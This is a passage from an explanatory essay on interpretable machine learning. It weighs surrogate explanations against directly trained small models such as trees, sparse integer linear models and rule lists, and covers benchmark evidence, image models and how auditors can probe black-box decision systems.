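Surrogates also predicted the true outcomes slightly better on average than white boxes trained directly. One reason this can happen is that ordinary algorithms don't always find the tree with the fewest errors on the training data. No surrogate of the same size can beat that tree on the training data, but it isn't necessarily the best tree for new cases. A black box can also remove noise. Suppose two applicants have almost identical records, and one repaid a loan while the other lost her job and didn't. A small tree trained on these outcomes might waste a test on telling them apart. If the black box gives both applicants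 the same prediction, a tree trained on its predictions has no reason to separate them.

The surrogates' advantage appeared only on datasets where the black box was already better. The study's design may also explain part of it. The researchers chose the best surrogate and the best directly trained white box by their results on the test data. They had five kinds of surrogate to choose from but only three kinds of directly trained white box, so the best surrogate was more likely to score well by chance.

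A surrogate that takes over the decisions in this way is no longer a surrogate in the usual sense. Its explanations describe the model that people actually use, so they can't misrepresent a hidden one. Its accuracy now matters instead of its fidelity to the black box, which is a poor substitute for accuracy. If a black box is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the surrogate disagrees with it on 50, the surrogate could be right on anywhere from 850 to 950.

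*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares white-box methods with each other but not with black boxes, so it can't show how much interpretability reduces accuracy. It does show that the choice of white box matters for some tasks. On 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, two methods usually performed best: the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns its curves by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. On 79 datasets with two classes, no method was reliably best, and the properties of the data didn't help predict which would be. This benchmark and the 2022 study draw on the same public collection, so they are not independent evidence about data in general.

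Small models can also take longer to build. In the 2026 benchmark, methods that explicitly aim for small models needed significantly more training time, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". The extra time matters little for a loan or parole model that will affect thousands of people.

In return, the modeller gets control. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, train linear models with whole-number weights by minimising

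share of training cases misclassified + C × number of non-zero weights

With 1,000 training cases and C = 0.01, a new feature is added only if it corrects more than ten cases. The modeller can therefore decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. The modeller can also require that more late payments never improve an applicant's score. This requirement protects every applicant if it applies to the model that makes the decisions, whereas imposing it on a surrogate would not change the black box and might even hide that the black box violates it.

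If no model with seven parts is accurate enough, a longer model may still allow short explanations of individual decisions. Rudin describes a bank that rejects an applicant if any one of hundreds of rules applies. Nobody could keep the whole list in mind, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one rule that applies to her, because that rule is enough to reject her whatever else is in her file.

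### Images and text

None of this evidence applies to images or text, where deep networks are much more accurate than small models. For example, a tree with seven leaves that tests single pixels would classify images much less accurately than a deep network.

The realistic alternative is to make part of a network readable, as the part-prototype classifiers from the experiments with readers do. One might label a bird a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of stored sparrows. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the deep networks they came from. The comparisons determine the prediction, so the explanation is not a guess made afterwards. But the layers that compute how similar two heads are remain a black box, and readers found one version hard to predict. Language models with built-in concepts have a similar limitation.

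### Choosing between them

For a new decision system that uses tabular data, the evidence favours trying a small model first and training black boxes for comparison. If the black box is no better, there is little reason to accept the risk of a model that nobody can follow. Rudin would go further and forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This seems easier to enforce, because a regulator can check a reported figure but can't easily prove that no good small model exists.

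If the black box is clearly more accurate, the choice depends on how serious the consequences of errors are. A gain of two percentage points could save lives in a hospital but matter very little in a marketing campaign. The gain also has to persist in everyday use, where people make mistakes entering data. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if staff enter 1 per cent of them incorrectly, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. If the model needed only three inputs, about 3 per cent of forms would.

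A directly trained model can't replace a surrogate when people need to understand decisions a black box has already made. If a bank used a neural network to reject someone last year, a new decision tree trained on repayment data might show how the bank should have decided, but it wouldn't explain how the network reached its decision. The same is true when the model belongs to another company or is being audited, because the task is to find out how that particular model behaves.

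In these situations an auditor can use a surrogate to find things to investigate. She should train it herself on inputs she has chosen, instead of accepting one from the owner. If the surrogate penalises people from certain postcodes, she can change only the postcode in real applications and see whether the model's decisions change. If they do, she has evidence from the model itself. If she can't query the model and has only a record of past decisions, she can't run this check. A surrogate can then show her patterns in the decisions, but not which features produced them.
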